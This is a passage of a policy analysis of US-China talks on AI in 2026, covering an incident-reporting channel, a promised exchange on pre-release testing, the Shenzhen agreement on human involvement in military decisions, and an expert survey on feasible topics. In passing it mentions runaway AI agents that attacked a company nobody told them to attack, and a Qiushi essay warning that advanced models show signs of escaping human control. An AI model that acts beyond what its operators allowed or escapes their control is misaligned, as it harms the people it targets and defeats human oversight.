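Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel was readily achievable but doubted that the two sides would use it effectively. A government also has to learn of an incident before it can report it, and Lim and Kok note that private companies have no part in the channel. This is a large gap because an AI company is usually the first to know that its agent has misbehaved. The company would have to tell its own government, which would then have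 to decide whether to tell its rival. Bessent said after the New York meeting that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. That is a reasonable position on liability, but it gives a company that expects blame a reason to wait until it is sure before reporting an incident.

It is also unclear what a country would have to do when it receives an alert. It might only have to acknowledge the alert, or it might have to hold off retaliation while the sender investigates. The sender might have to hand over technical records to show that an attack was an accident. One of Sun Chenghao's suggestions to Lim and Kok was a system for classifying incidents, so that both sides know how serious an alert is. Writing such a system would be the kind of standards work that supporters of the reliability proposal recommend.

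### The promise on testing

The American government came closest to that proposal on 10 November 2026, when Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Looking ahead to the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also expected them to share practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

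This is nearly the agenda MacCarthy and Schonander had proposed in July. But Bessent described an expectation, not an agreement, and did not say what the pre-release tests would measure. They might check for hallucinations and defective code, or only for whether a model helps people make bioweapons.

ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called at the same dinner for wider cooperation in trade, science and technology, and for careful management of differences. It attributes the plan to exchange testing methods to Bessent alone. Two days later, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported the dialogue but accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. China Daily is state-owned, so the editorial is some evidence that Beijing sees AI cooperation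 and export restrictions as linked.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that their agreement on human involvement in military decisions was one of the trip's main achievements.

His words can be read in two ways. AsiaOne quotes him as saying, in the same sentence, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A small armed drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but might not break the second. Involvement is also a weaker requirement than control. An officer who approves 200 targets in ten minutes is involved in the decision but has only three seconds for each target.

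In the Chinese account, by contrast, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control. The article does not mention a military agreement, an exchange on testing, the incident channel or another round of the dialogue.

Beijing has not denied Bessent's version, and a general principle of human control would cover weapons too. But Xi had used almost the same phrase in July, so its appearance in November does not show that he accepted anything new. Both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024, so anyone could quote it back to them, whereas the public record of the Shenzhen agreement consists of an American official's television interview. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge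 of military AI*, at the end of the month, that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

It is unclear whether the second round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the American side may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. But Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's interview describes a separate meeting of experts or officials on AI. If one took place, it produced no published result comparable to the Washington texts.

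### Trump, Xi and the Qiushi essay

Trump and Xi differ in public on how much control AI needs. During Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Shortly after Xi left, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

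In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

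The essay makes it easier for party officials to discuss loss of control with Americans, because they look to the party journal *Qiushi* to learn which ideas are acceptable. It does not commit the government to anything, though, and a state that is behind in a race has an obvious interest in warning about speed. The essay is also about machines that escape their makers' control, which is a very different problem from everyday errors.

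Trump's objection to regulation and new guardrails need not block the reliability proposal, because exchanging test methods requires neither. His rejection of calls to work with China is harder to reconcile with Bessent's plans. This difference suggests that the dialogue depends heavily on Bessent, who also has a trade agreement to protect.

### What former negotiators think is feasible

Before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked experts which subjects the two governments could usefully discuss, and ChinaTalk published the results. Seven of the experts were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six took part in Track 2 talks on AI safety. They rated twelve subjects from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress) and for value (how much the subject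 mattered for reducing serious risks).

Four subjects led when Kimmel combined the two ratings:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that AI models could make easier to carry out
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- a renewed discussion of nuclear risk

Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but they disagreed about how feasible it was. The former officials rated only two subjects above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, where the two governments had already reached an agreement, and using new models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The Track 2 participants were more optimistic about nearly every subject.

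Of the leading subjects Kimmel names, the software result is the closest to reliability. Everyone who uses open-source software benefits when someone repairs it, and an American bank and a Chinese one may run the same code. Kimmel does not name ordinary reliability, meaning models that do their work consistently, as a leading subject.

The survey is small, and Kimmel found the participants through personal connections and referrals. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating from 1 to 5 would move the average by 0.57 points, which could reorder subjects with similar ratings. The survey included no serving officials and no group of Chinese negotiators, so the feasibility ratings are mostly American guesses about what Beijing would accept, though they are informed guesses from people who have attended such talks.

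Kimmel says weapons-related and non-state threats rate highly because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align. Supporters of starting with reliability give the same reasons for their choice. Kimmel also follows the sixth premise in recommending a working group that begins with inexpensive exchanges of information and builds up to real technical and political cooperation. Both sides therefore agree on starting small but disagree about which subject should come first.

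Kimmel considers it a serious possibility that both governments want to talk and do nothing. A dialogue can fill a gap in a summit statement, make a government look responsible, or delay binding rules. Agreements can also fail because nobody can apply their terms. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets "with the intent of" giving its companies an advantage, but neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A channel for accidental AI incidents would face a similar problem, because whether an incident is an accident also depends on intent.

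### The dispute over the agenda

Writers who want the talks to succeed disagree about the purpose of the talks, most sharply over bargaining. McGuire wants negotiated constraints, including modest ones on the United States, while MacCarthy and Schonander want neither side to make concessions.

Sheehan also rejects bargaining, on practical grounds, because the problem of keeping advanced AI safe keeps changing, and a government that works on it half-heartedly, as a concession to another, will do it badly. If Chinese officials were interested only in trading safety for chips, Sheehan would have the Americans walk away. In the meantime, American officials can learn whether their counterparts understand a risk. A statement that China takes it "very seriously" proves nothing, but an hour of detailed questions usually shows whether anyone has worked on it.

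That argument is persuasive for measures that each country wants anyway. It is less persuasive for a measure worth taking only if the rival takes it too, such as delaying a release, which is the case McGuire has in mind. Neither kind of talk would make the other unnecessary.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, proposed a third purpose, crisis management. The two governments would define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. He also wanted Washington to consider whether China could receive some protection from the defensive use of models like Mythos, though he recognised that giving China access had become "politically radioactive". In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander thought his mechanism was more than the next phase of talks could deliver. Two months later the governments agreed on an incident channel.

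Triolo was therefore right about the direction, but the governments have not announced any red lines, the demanding part of his plan. MacCarthy and Schonander had allowed for a promise to make contact outside scheduled meetings when something urgent happened, and the current channel amounts to little more than that.

Xiao's approach combines parts of the others. It starts with misuse by non-state actors, for which the two governments could draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities and of critical infrastructure that deserves protection. For malfunctions, Xiao suggests a joint technical group that meets regularly. Xiao thinks these meetings need a tolerable political climate and advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round.

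The US government did not follow that advice. American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying models less than two weeks before the New York meeting, and the Commerce Department moved to tighten chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Both meetings went ahead, but these hostile measures may help explain why the meetings have yielded so little technical work.

McGuire, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander all agree that the safety talks should stay separate from export controls. The governments' arrangement makes this difficult because, by the Chinese account, the dialogue is part of the trade consultations, and the same two men lead both. An impasse over tariffs or chips could also stop the AI talks, and each side will be tempted to exchange a concession in one set of talks for a concession in the other.

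One advantage of the arrangement is that the trade consultations, which had reached their eighth round by September, provide a routine. Routines helped the naval agreement survive worse crises than a tariff dispute. Another advantage is that Bessent and He have authority that specialists lack. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, because companies and universities understand the newest risks while governments make the decisions. By MacCarthy and Schonander's account, one delegation in Geneva had the expertise and the other had the authority. Both delegations in New York had authority, but neither government announced a technical group to work under them.

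### What came first

Set out by date, the subjects appear in almost the reverse of the order that the sixth premise would lead one to expect.

| Subject | Date | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human control of nuclear decisions** | November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| **Keeping models from non-state actors** | May 2026 | Subject of a planned protocol | A dialogue, with no subject named |
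| **Incident channel** | September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |
| **Testing models before release** | November 2026 | Expected | Not in the Shenzhen text |
| **Human involvement in military decisions** | November 2026 | Agreed | A general call for human control |

The governments took up nuclear weapons first, not reliability, and then moved on to fears of cyberattacks by non-state actors and a channel for emergencies. Testing entered the official plans only after those subjects, and so far only the American side has promised to discuss it. That promise may mainly concern dangerous capabilities.

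The incident channel could be counted as reliability work, since it exists partly to report agents that escape their operators. Bessent named runaway agents as a risk after the New York meeting, and an agent that attacks a company nobody told it to attack has failed to do what it should. But the governments took up such failures as a threat to national security, alongside a memorandum on military crises, and not because they were technical and unthreatening, which was the reason for starting with reliability.

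The record also cannot disprove the sixth premise, because the United States and China never began with reliability and nobody knows where that would have led. It does contradict the stronger claim that rivals must settle modest technical questions before they can approach military ones.

The most likely explanation for the order is that the sensitivity of a subject doesn't determine how much work an agreement takes. Nuclear weapons are extremely sensitive, but the 2024 commitment took one sentence and bound each side only to what it already intended. Comparing test methods is much less sensitive, but it requires experts, repeated meetings, decisions about secrecy and some disclosure of how one's own models fail. Leaders who want a result at a summit will naturally choose the agreement that takes less work.

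If that is right, cooperation may spread from crises down to technical detail, the reverse of the order Imbrie and Kania laid out in 2019. The incident channel cannot work well until engineers have agreed on what counts as an incident and how to grade it. In the Caixin essay, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that notification helps only after something has gone wrong, so the natural next subject is what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. He sees an obstacle in an American idea that has become policy.

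This would still be spillover in Ernst Haas's sense, with one task creating a need for another, but it would lead to work on reliability rather than start with it. It has not happened yet. The first sign would be named contacts for the channel or a date for the exchange on testing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.
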